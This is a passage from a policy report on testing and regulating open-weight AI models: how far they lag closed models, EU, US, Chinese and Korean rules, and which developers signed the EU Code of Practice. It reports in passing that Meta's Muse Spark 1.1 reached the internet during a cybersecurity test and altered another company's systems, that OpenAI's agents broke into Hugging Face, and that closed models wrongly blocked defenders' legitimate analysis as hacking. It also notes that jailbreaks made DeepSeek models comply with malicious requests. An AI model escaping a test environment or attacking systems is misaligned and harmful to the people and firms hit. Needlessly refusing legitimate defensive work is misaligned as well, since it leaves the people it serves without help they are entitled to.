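| Testing modified copies | Skilled researchers, chips and secure storage | Yes, with early access to the weights |
| Judging dangerous results | Specialists in biology or cybersecurity | Yes |
| Long tasks | Simulated networks and several harnesses | Yes |
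| Deciding on the release | A written limit and someone who can delay the release | No |
| Checking later modifications | The original test and a record of its results | Partly; the modifier has to run it |

Open-weight developers have one advantage in working with a shared tester. A leak of their weights would do much less harm to a developer that plans to publish them next month than to a company with a closed model, whose weights may be its most valuable property. The tester would still have to guard any modified copies that turned out to be dangerous, particularly if the developer then cancelled the release.

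RAND's *Canary* is a possible model for this arrangement. It is a philanthropically funded joint project with METR to develop methods for evaluating models before release and share the results, and it aims to lower the barriers to responsible research. Small laboratories could reuse its methods even if Canary never tests their models.

Not every laboratory needs the full programme. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* that evaluations should provide meaningful information about risk without excessive burden. One way to apply this is to start with a cheap comparison between the model and open models already in circulation. If a modified copy of a modest model is clearly weaker than those, weeks of specialist testing would add little. A developer that modifies an existing model could also ask it the same safety questions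 before and after the changes. A mid-sized laboratory near the frontier can't rely on a comparison with open models, because its model may be more capable than anything people can already download.

### How soon a risk reaches open models

Closed models usually reach a new level of ability first, so tests of them give open-weight developers some warning. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were four months behind on average, using an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model of any kind was not significantly better. It counted the time between the two dates as the lag for that day.

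The estimated lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch required the open model to beat the older leader in at least 5% of resampled estimates, which is a fairly lenient test. If the open model's central score has to be higher, the lag grows to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. The leading closed laboratories also keep some of their best models unreleased. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, supports the first reason, finding a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

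AISI's comparison from July 2026 is more useful for judging danger, but it covers only cyber tasks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The models' safeguards did little to hinder the tests.

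A more recent measurement is at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its research, reports that in October 2026 the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, scored about as high as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would put a comparable open model between August and November. AISI warns against predicting this from its results, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump. GLM-5.2 stalled after about 11 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, while Mythos Preview averaged 22. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3 together and found it the strongest open model so far on offensive cyber tasks, but far behind the leading American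 models. The comparison was with newer competitors, so it does not show whether Kimi K3 had caught up with the leading models of April.

Open-weight models already have some dangerous abilities. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

A developer that has to prepare a new test gets less warning than the full lag between closed and open models. If a government institute publishes its findings one month after a closed model appears, and a laboratory needs three months to build and run a similar test, a five-month lag leaves one month to spare. Most small laboratories have more time because they are also behind the leading open developers, but a mid-sized laboratory that competes with Z.AI or Moonshot may not.

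Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, so the first people able to misuse them will mostly be well resourced. But Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. After developers release a large open model with a dangerous ability, defenders may therefore have only months before a model with the same ability can run on an ordinary computer.

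Training compute is a poor predictor of when this will happen. Epoch estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It scored 148 on Epoch's index. GPT-5, released almost six months earlier, scored 150 with roughly eleven times as much compute, though Epoch calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative.

### Whether openness makes testing better

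Supporters of open models argue that publishing the weights helps make AI safer. An industry letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, says that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while a broad community can examine open models, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards. The companies behind the letter have a commercial interest in this view. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), a think tank commentary, also says that open systems are not inherently less secure.

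There is good evidence that researchers can do more with open models. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined how published studies used language models. Most of the studies that fine-tuned a model or examined its internal workings needed the weights. Researchers who used closed models almost always just prompted them and studied the answers. Tampering evaluations require fine-tuning, so an outsider can rarely run one on a closed model without the company's help.

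Open models also make it easier to check someone else's result. A company can change or withdraw a hosted model, which may prevent a second team from repeating the first team's test. With downloaded weights, both teams can use exactly the same model. AISI says some of its safety research depends on this access. Governments also use this access for evaluations. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models and later GLM-5.2, which it found probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open model at its release.

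Open models can also help defenders directly. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A critic quoted in the same article says attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

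Outsiders can learn more about an open model than a closed one, but usually only after its release. If they publish a weakness, attackers can read about it and keep using the vulnerable version. The extra scrutiny has not made open models safer than closed ones so far. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that a tracker from the safety company Gray Swan found open models generally more vulnerable to manipulation.

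Developers can find and fix some problems before they publish the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend research into staged release, in which a developer first gives people partial access, watches for unexpected uses and adjusts its safeguards or plans. For example, a laboratory could host the model for two months while a few outside teams test the weights under contract. A small laboratory might lose some users if a competitor publishes first, but during those two months it could still fix the model or decide to keep it closed.

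## How national rules treat open-weight releases

The EU waives part of its paperwork for open-source models, but not for the most powerful ones. California, New York and Illinois apply the same duties to open and closed models. The US government leaves open models out of its voluntary tests, and China mainly regulates the companies that offer a model to the public as a service.

### An open release in the EU

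Suppose a company with 30 employees publishes the small model from the earlier comparison of laws, which took 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train. The EU treats it as a general-purpose model, so Article 53 of the AI Act applies. The company is exempt from some of the duties if its release meets three conditions:

- The licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model.
- The weights are public, along with information about the model's architecture and how to use it.
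- The company does not charge for the model or make money from it in a similar way.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain which licences qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemptions. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires companies with many users to seek a separate agreement. Meta's Llama licences set such a condition for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A developer may still require credit and include narrow, clearly defined safety restrictions. It may also sell support, as long as nobody has to buy it to use the model.

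The standard software licences Apache 2.0 and MIT easily meet the licence condition of the European exemption. According to the Manhattan Institute think tank's proposal *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, 81% of Chinese open releases above 20 billion parameters use one of them, compared with 29% of American ones. Chinese developers are therefore probably more likely to qualify for the exemption.

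A company that qualifies does not have to write technical documentation for the AI Office or prepare information for firms that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it does not need a representative there either. The saving is modest, since The Future Society put the cost of technical documentation at €20,000 to €30,000.

The company must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data because, according to the Act's recitals, publishing a model's weights does not necessarily reveal what data it was trained on or whether the developer respected copyright. The policy has to cover how the developer finds and obeys notices from rights holders who do not want their work used. The summary describes the main data sources and lists the websites that supplied the most text. The Commission's template asks small firms for a shorter list of websites.

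The exemption does not cover models in the systemic-risk category. If the company published the middle model, which took 1.26 × 10²⁵ operations to train, it would have all the Article 53 duties, plus the evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security duties in Article 55. The company could argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk despite the compute, but the Commission would decide.

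Under the recitals, an open licence is not enough to exempt a systemic-risk model from these duties. The Commission wants early notice of planned open releases because, according to the recitals, it may be harder to make a model comply once its weights are public. It is reasonable to treat the two tiers differently, because publication gives other firms much of what the documentation duties are meant to provide but doesn't reduce the risk of misuse.

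### When a modifier becomes a provider

A firm that modifies someone else's model can become its provider under EU law. The Commission's guidelines draw the line at one-third of the computing power used to train the original. For the middle model:

1.26 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 = 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

With 70 billion parameters, the modifier would have to train the model on

4.2 × 10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 70 × 10⁹) = 10¹³ tokens,

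or 10 trillion, which is a third of the original training text. At the invented chip price used earlier for tests of modified copies, this would cost about $5.8 million. An insurer that fine-tuned the model on 100 million tokens of its own documents would use one hundred-thousandth of the threshold amount.

A lower limit applies if the modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute went into the original model. The limit is then one-third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 10²⁵ operations if the original is a systemic-risk model and 10²³ otherwise. For the small model, this reduces the limit from 2.4 × 10²³ to 3.3 × 10²² operations, or from about $333,000 of computing to $46,000. A modifier can usually avoid the lower limit if the original developer has published the model's size and the number of training tokens, because the formula given earlier uses only those two figures.

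A developer that modifies an ordinary general-purpose model enough to be treated as a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it added. It can also use the open-source exemption if it publishes the modified model under a qualifying licence. If the original was a systemic-risk model, however, the developer becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model and must notify the European Commission and evaluate the model.

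The rule is clear, and it gives nearly all downstream firms no new duties as model providers. But compute is a weak indicator of how much a modification changes a model's safety. As earlier evidence showed, a small amount of ordinary fine-tuning can erode a model's refusals. In that case, the Act's rules for model providers don't require the modifier to test the result, even though the original test may no longer be valid.

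### State laws and the California amendments

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois have no open-source exemption. California's definition of deployment includes making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, so publishing the weights counts as deployment. Of the three invented models, only the large one is above the threshold, and its developer would have to publish a transparency report by the day it released the weights.

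California's text also largely protects downstream modifiers. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A developer's own fine-tuning counts towards its total, but a firm that downloads a large model and trains it a little further has not itself used the computing power that went into the original, so the more natural reading is that the firm is not a frontier developer.

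Open-source developers have persuaded California legislators to change bills written as if a single company controls its product. SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. Open-source developers objected that no developer could shut down a downloaded copy, and the bill's author limited the duty to models that the developer still controlled.

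*Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes a more recent change to a law on software in general. California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires companies that provide operating systems to ask for a user's age at account setup and pass an age range to apps. Volunteers maintain many versions of the free operating system Linux, and some versions have no central accounts. The law also appeared to make people responsible for merely contributing code. After complaints, legislators revised it to exclude components and anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets others copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach.

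Slater concludes that a developer's duties should depend on what it knows and controls, and that openness alone should not exempt it. He also points out that winning such changes takes legal and technical expertise that many small projects lack. The age law does not show how legislators would treat a dangerous AI model, because a Linux volunteer who skips an age check creates a much smaller risk.

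### The American federal position

The Trump administration supported open models before it had a testing framework. Reuters' *White House unveils artificial intelligence policy plan* (2025) reports that the administration's July 2025 AI policy plan called on developers to make open models freely available worldwide. A year later, while officials were writing the framework, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly asked that it cover all highly capable models, open or closed, according to one source familiar with the discussions cited in Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*.

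Officials rejected that approach, at least at first. On 4 August 2026 they showed the framework to companies at the White House. The framework defined a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either term, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It also stated that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release. Three people familiar with the policy confirmed the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

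The exemption looked temporary from the start. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that, at the same meeting, officials told the companies they might add open models later. *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing WIRED, reported that by 13 August the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier.

There is no public sign that the change happened. On 24 November a White House official again described the administration's policy as "strong support" for open-weight models. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* reported that statement and still described open models as outside the voluntary tests. The White House accord's December timetable, as CNA reports it, does not mention open weights.

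The exemption spares a small laboratory some work. Axios reports that during the government's 30-day review, a company would have to limit its employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who used it. But an exempt laboratory gets no government findings before it publishes the weights.

Government testers can still examine an open model after its release, as they did with Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published less than two weeks before the White House meeting, includes a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw into a complete working attack. A voluntary framework would have done little to persuade Kimi K3's developer to take part. Joseph Hoefer, a policy adviser quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said such a framework was never the right tool for Chinese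 models.

Federal policy may change again in the new year. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force created on 4 October, has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to recommend how to oversee AI. Its head, Jay Clayton, is considering compulsory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that he has warned that people can use released open-source models for good or "nefarious" purposes.

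### Disclosing the use of Chinese models

In November the administration was also considering requiring American companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese AI models, including open-weight ones, according to The Straits Times. The requirement would affect downstream firms more than developers, and it would apply based on a model's country of origin, regardless of its test results.

Two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives want to go further. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a joint report, which found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. It also warned that ordinary evaluations may miss some of the models' security properties. The chairmen compare this to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that spread through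 small and rural telephone networks and that Congress later paid to remove.

The report's 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The investigators looked at three companies. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash has approved several Chinese model families, and Anysphere built the main model for its coding tool, Cursor, on one from Moonshot.

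A disclosure rule would need to define when a modified model still counts as Chinese. The Manhattan Institute reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face, and that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 started from Chinese models. A small firm might download an American company's model without knowing it was built from a Chinese one. Disclosure would take little work if every developer had to name the model it started from, but much more if each user had to investigate.

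Lawmakers have evidence for some of their security concerns. CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaking techniques, compared with 8% for American reference models. But OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the same study, so openness alone does not explain the weakness. The Manhattan Institute cites these results to argue against dependence on Chinese models, but it also says there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a hidden vulnerability in one.

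### China and South Korea

Because China's Interim Measures cover public services, they do not clearly apply to a company that only publishes weights for download. A company that runs a public chatbot on those weights must complete the security assessment and filing. Under the February 2024 technical document, companies building on someone else's model were to use one the regulator had already accepted. This made an unfiled foreign model hard to use even if its licence allowed it.

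China may soon restrict open releases through export law. In October the Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that the draft could also limit the overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. Because anyone abroad can download published weights, such a rule could in effect stop developers from publishing them. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) had already reported analysts' warnings that regulation might soon change.

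Developers have started to adjust. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba announced its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, and that Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before release. Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Z.AI acted before the October draft, so not every precaution was a response to it.

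A Chinese restriction would also affect small firms in other countries. Models already downloaded would keep working, but firms that rely on free Chinese models could lose access to newer and safer versions.

South Korea's AI Basic Act makes no exception for open weights. If a model meets the Act's conditions, its developer has the same duties to assess risks and manage incidents whether it publishes the model or hosts it. The Act's compute threshold excludes many strong open models, such as Kimi K2.5, which used about one-seventeenth of the threshold amount by Epoch's estimate. A company that offers a service built on such a model can still have other duties, such as telling users that the service relies on generative AI.

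### Duties that assume a hosted service

Several duties are clear for a company that runs a model on its own servers but hard to apply to a company that has released the weights.

| Duty | Where it applies | What a developer can do after publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for incidents | EU systemic-risk models; South Korea | Follow public reports and give users a way to contact it |
| Report serious incidents | EU systemic-risk models; California, New York and Illinois | Report the incidents it learns about |
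| Protect the weights from theft | EU systemic-risk models; safety frameworks of large American developers | Nothing further for weights that are already public |
| Correct or withdraw the model | EU | Publish a corrected version and remove its own download page |
| Stop illegal use and restrict accounts | China, for public services | Little; the company running the service has to act |

The EU's Code of Practice covers monitoring in the most detail. Its signatories agree to tell people who modify or use their models how to report a serious incident, and to look for incidents in sources such as news stories, police reports and research papers. A first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, after the developer learns that its model was involved. A small company can manage this, but it may never hear about misuse that a company hosting the model would have seen in its logs.

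Incident reporting works similarly in the American states, where the deadlines also depend on what the developer knows or has good reason to believe, so the developer does not have to inspect private copies. The definition of an incident also fits open models only partly. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk, whoever was running the model. It also includes injuries that follow unauthorised access to the weights, but this does not apply to public weights because anyone may access them.

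Lawmakers have done better at adapting the security duty to open-weight releases. California asks large developers to explain how they protect "unreleased" weights. Signatories of the EU Code likewise have to secure a systemic-risk model's weights only until they publish or delete them. A laboratory planning an open release still has to protect the weights beforehand, since a thief could otherwise get the model before testing is finished.

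A developer's control over its model matters most when a regulator wants the model withdrawn. The AI Office can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. An open-weight developer can do no more than delete its own page and ask Hugging Face to remove copies. A proportionate regulator would probably accept those steps, but the EU AI Act has no explicit provision on this for open models. Given the size of the maximum fine, small developers would benefit from a written answer on whether those steps are enough.

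Clayton's plans raise the same difficulty. He told an interviewer that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, according to MeriTalk. Responsibility is easy to assign when OpenAI or Anthropic runs the agent, but harder when someone downloads a small laboratory's model, removes its safeguards and uses it in an attack.

### Whether open and closed models should face the same tests

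On 24 July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies published a letter urging the government not to prohibit open weights or impose "premature restrictions" on them. They argue that open models let start-ups and universities build on advanced AI without training their own, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. More than 250 organisations had signed by September, according to Slater.

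The breach of Hugging Face in July supports the argument about defence. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the company's staff used an open model after the safeguards of advanced closed models wrongly flagged their analysis of the attack as hacking and blocked it. Closed developers could solve this problem by giving trusted defenders a less restricted version, but defenders would first need the developers' approval.

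The letter's signatories support rigorous evaluation and red teaming, although the debate around the letter makes them seem more hostile to testing. They want the government to help pay for shared evaluation tools. They also concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. OpenAI signed the letter even though it had reportedly joined Anthropic in asking for open models to be covered. These positions are compatible because a government can test open models without banning them.

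Anthropic did not sign the statement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he disagreed with parts of it because a sufficiently capable open model could help someone use public information to make a biological weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly asked that coverage depend on how capable a model is, regardless of how the developer releases it. The Straits Times notes that both sides also have money at stake, since open models increase demand for Nvidia's chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models.

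*US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that open-weight and closed models should undergo the same review. Its best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy argues that it would be strange if publishing the weights exempted version 1.2 from the tests that version 1.1 should pass.

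Critics argue that testing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models. This is true, but it understates how much control a hosting company keeps. A better reply is that a developer can have modified copies tested before release and keep the weights private if the results are bad.

MacCarthy also wants the government to be able to ban open models that fail testing. The usual objection is that copies spread worldwide within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. He points out that most people get models through platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, and American law can reach both. A ban would therefore reduce ordinary use considerably, and it would work best against the largest models, which few people can run at home. He accepts that foreign servers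 would remain a problem and proposes cooperation with China.

The Manhattan Institute proposes a bargain to encourage tested open releases. The leading American laboratories want protection (a "safe harbour") from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together on security and stop others from copying their models' abilities. In return, each laboratory that used this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed an independent risk evaluation.

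The proposal would give downstream firms a regular supply of American models with outside test results, which few open models have now. But its supporters admit that each model would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property, and that few may meet all three conditions. A fixed schedule could also pressure evaluators to approve a model on time. Mid-sized laboratories that publish their own weights might be hurt because they would have to compete with free models from much richer companies.

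## Whether developers follow a standard only for a large market

When a country introduces a testing rule, a developer can follow it everywhere, follow it only there, or keep its models out of that country. The cost and predictability of the rules seem to matter as much to this choice as the size of the market. The evidence partly supports a claim often made by people who worry about fragmentation, that developers adapt only to very large markets and so a small country that sets its own tests will lose access to models.

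### The Brussels effect

The usual explanation of how one market's rules spread comes from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the European Union exports its standards without needing international institutions or other countries' cooperation. A company changes its product to sell in Europe. If it is then cheaper to sell one version everywhere, customers elsewhere get a product that meets European rules, even if their governments never adopted them.

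The theory has five conditions:

1. Market size. The market must be too valuable for companies to give up. In Global Finance's *How the European Union Rules the World*, an interview, Bradford says few companies can afford to abandon trade with the EU's relatively wealthy consumers.
2. Regulatory capacity. The authorities need the expertise to write workable rules and the power to enforce them.
3. Strict rules. If another country's rules were stricter, companies that met those would already comply.
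4. Targets that cannot move away. Investors can move their capital to a country with lighter rules, but consumers mostly stay where they are.
5. Products that are costly to split by region. If a company can cheaply make a European version and another for everyone else, the European rules stay in Europe.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied this theory to the AI Act while it was still a proposal. They distinguished a de facto effect, in which companies change what they sell abroad, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the law. They tentatively expected parts of the Act to have both effects. They thought the de facto effect was likely for medical devices and some software for managing workers, but less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional.

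The proposal did not yet have special rules for large general-purpose models. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the effect might still extend to these models, because their developers would want products built on them to meet European requirements by default. They also suggested that customers elsewhere might treat European compliance as a sign of quality. That could be particularly useful to a small, little-known supplier.

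### Hosted models and open weights

The five conditions fit hosted models better than open-weight ones.

| Condition | Hosted models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | Leaving Europe means losing paying customers | Free downloads earn nothing directly; Europe matters for paid hosting, support and reputation |
| Regulatory capacity | The AI Office can have a model restricted and fine its provider | The Office cannot recall copies, and may struggle to collect a fine from a firm with no business in Europe |
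| Strict rules | The EU requires evaluation at a tenth of the compute that triggers the American state laws | The same above the systemic-risk line; less paperwork below it for models that qualify as open source |
| Targets that cannot move away | Customers stay in Europe, and the provider can usually tell where they are | Users stay in Europe but can obtain copies from elsewhere |
| Products costly to split | Retraining is costly to split; filters and access are easy to split | Everyone downloads the same weights; the licence can differ by country |

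The fifth condition affects tests and safeguards differently. Once a developer has evaluated a model for the EU's AI Office, it has the results when it releases the model elsewhere. If the results lead it to retrain the model, it will probably release the retrained version everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that making two versions can require a developer to change a fundamental feature early on and then maintain two sets of technology. But a company that hosts its model can apply a filter in France and not in Brazil. It can also send its full test report to the AI Office and publish nothing. European rules are therefore more likely to spread testing to other countries than to spread safeguards or published evidence.

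Any change to an open-weight model reaches everyone who downloads it. But a company that gives its model away and sells nothing in Europe has little financial reason to make the change.

China shows that a large market is not enough to make developers follow a standard elsewhere. It has a strict test with a published pass mark, yet Siegmann and Anderljung expected its rules to have little de facto effect abroad, partly because companies often already make separate products for China. The test mainly concerns what a chatbot says, so a company can meet much of it with filters used only in its Chinese product.

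### When a country is worth the cost

The cost formula given earlier also provides a condition for entering a market. A developer that already complies in one jurisdiction will serve another if

expected profit > (1 − *s*)*C* + *d*

As before, *C* is the cost of the tests, *s* the share the developer can reuse and *d* the cost of local paperwork. Expected profit is what the developer expects to earn in the new country before these compliance costs.

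With the same invented figures, *C* = $1 million, *s* = 0.8 and *d* = $0.2 million, the right-hand side is 0.2 × $1 million + $0.2 million = $0.4 million, so the developer skips a country worth $0.3 million. If that country's authority accepted all the existing tests, *s* would be 1, the cost would fall to $0.2 million and the developer would serve it.

A unique national test costs a large company about as much as a small one, but the large company can expect more profit from the country. A company with a well-known product might expect $3 million where a small laboratory expects $0.3 million. The test would then drive out the small laboratory and leave the large company with less competition.

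A small country without testing rules adds no compliance cost that would keep developers away. Small countries can also share rules. Suppose each of the EU's 27 members were worth $0.1 million to a developer. If complying with each country's separate rules cost the $0.4 million, the developer would skip all of them. Under common rules, it would pay $0.4 million once to reach a market worth $2.7 million.

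Uncertainty about fines raises the expected cost further, even if the tests and paperwork stay the same. A developer that saw a 2% chance of a $15 million fine might add the expected loss of $0.3 million, bringing the total to $0.7 million. A market worth $0.5 million would then no longer be attractive.

Other governments can make tests easier to reuse by copying an existing law, but this does not always reduce a developer's costs. If a country had no testing law before, its new law adds paperwork even if the developer can reuse every test.

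ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) argues that the EU uses market access and laws that apply abroad to impose rules on people who had no say in them, with little regard for local conditions. A government may still have good reasons to copy EU law, but copying the whole system mainly to keep access to a few models would be expensive if the government could accept European test results instead.

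### Who signed the EU Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is a useful test of the theory because companies can choose whether to sign it, while the AI Act binds them either way. About 26 companies were among the first to sign (Kroet, 2025, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*). By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories and one partial signatory.

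| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed in full: large American companies | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow |
| Signed in full: others | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias, WRITER |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
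| Not on the list | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Tencent, Z.AI |

Meta said the Code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. xAI accepted the chapter that contains the testing commitments, so testing was probably not its main objection. It has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The Chinese companies may not have refused outright, since there is no deadline for signing.

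The benefits of signing explain these differences better than market size or open weights. Market size cannot explain them because the European market is open to all of these companies, and open weights cannot because Mistral, Google and OpenAI have all published weights and signed. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission promises to focus enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. These benefits matter most to a company that plans to keep selling advanced models in Europe. The US administration, however, accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

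A small company's signature on the Code is weak evidence that it tests for dangerous capabilities. The Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers with systemic-risk models. For most of the smaller signatories, signing probably means filling in a standard documentation form and adopting a copyright policy. Many of them are European, so Europe is their home market.

Some small signatories have also disappeared from the list. In April 2026 the European Commission named 28 full signatories. By September, eight little-known companies were no longer on it, including Lawise, Accexible and Cyber Institute, and AI Studio Delta had joined. The list includes no reasons for the changes. The eight companies may have found the Code too burdensome, or they may not have been providers of general-purpose models.

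### Models withheld from Europe

Meta and Tencent have both published weights on terms that excluded Europeans, and both have since released models without those terms.

| Model | Release | Licence | Territorial exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent HunyuanVideo | December 2024 | Tencent's own | EU, UK and South Korea |
| Meta Llama 4 | April 2025 | Meta's own | Individuals and companies based in the EU |
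| Tencent Hunyuan Image 3.0 | September 2025 | Tencent's own | EU, UK and South Korea |
| Tencent Hy3 | 2026 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Meta Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Apache 2.0 | None |

#### Meta

In 2024, Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* linked the decision to privacy law and noted that Meta would release the models in Britain, which has similar data protection rules.

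If only market size mattered, Meta should have chosen the EU over Britain. The entry condition can explain the decision if Meta expected higher or less predictable costs in the EU. But those costs seem to have come from privacy law. IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* suggested that the AI Act was behind the later Llama 4 exclusion, but this was the outlet's interpretation. Meta also publicly criticized European regulation, so it may have withheld the models partly to pressure lawmakers.

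In August 2026, Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* still applied the restriction to the multimodal models in Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4. But it allowed a company based outside the EU to build these models into a product and sell it to Europeans, and to use developers in its European office. A start-up in Lyon therefore could not build on Llama 4's multimodal models, although an American competitor could do so and sell the product in Lyon. The restriction does not cover text-only Llama models.

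Meta avoids giving the weights directly to European firms, which puts downstream firms there at a disadvantage. Europeans can still use the models through other companies' products, and this weakens the argument that Meta was trying to avoid the European market.

Meta dropped its earlier territorial exclusions for Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model with 30 billion parameters. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes its release on 10 August under Apache 2.0, which has no territorial limits. The AI Office had gained its enforcement powers only eight days before, which suggests that fear of enforcement was not the main reason for the earlier exclusions.

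Competition is a more likely reason for the change. *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) describes the release as an attempt to win developers back from Chinese rivals such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. A licence that excluded European firms would have made this harder.

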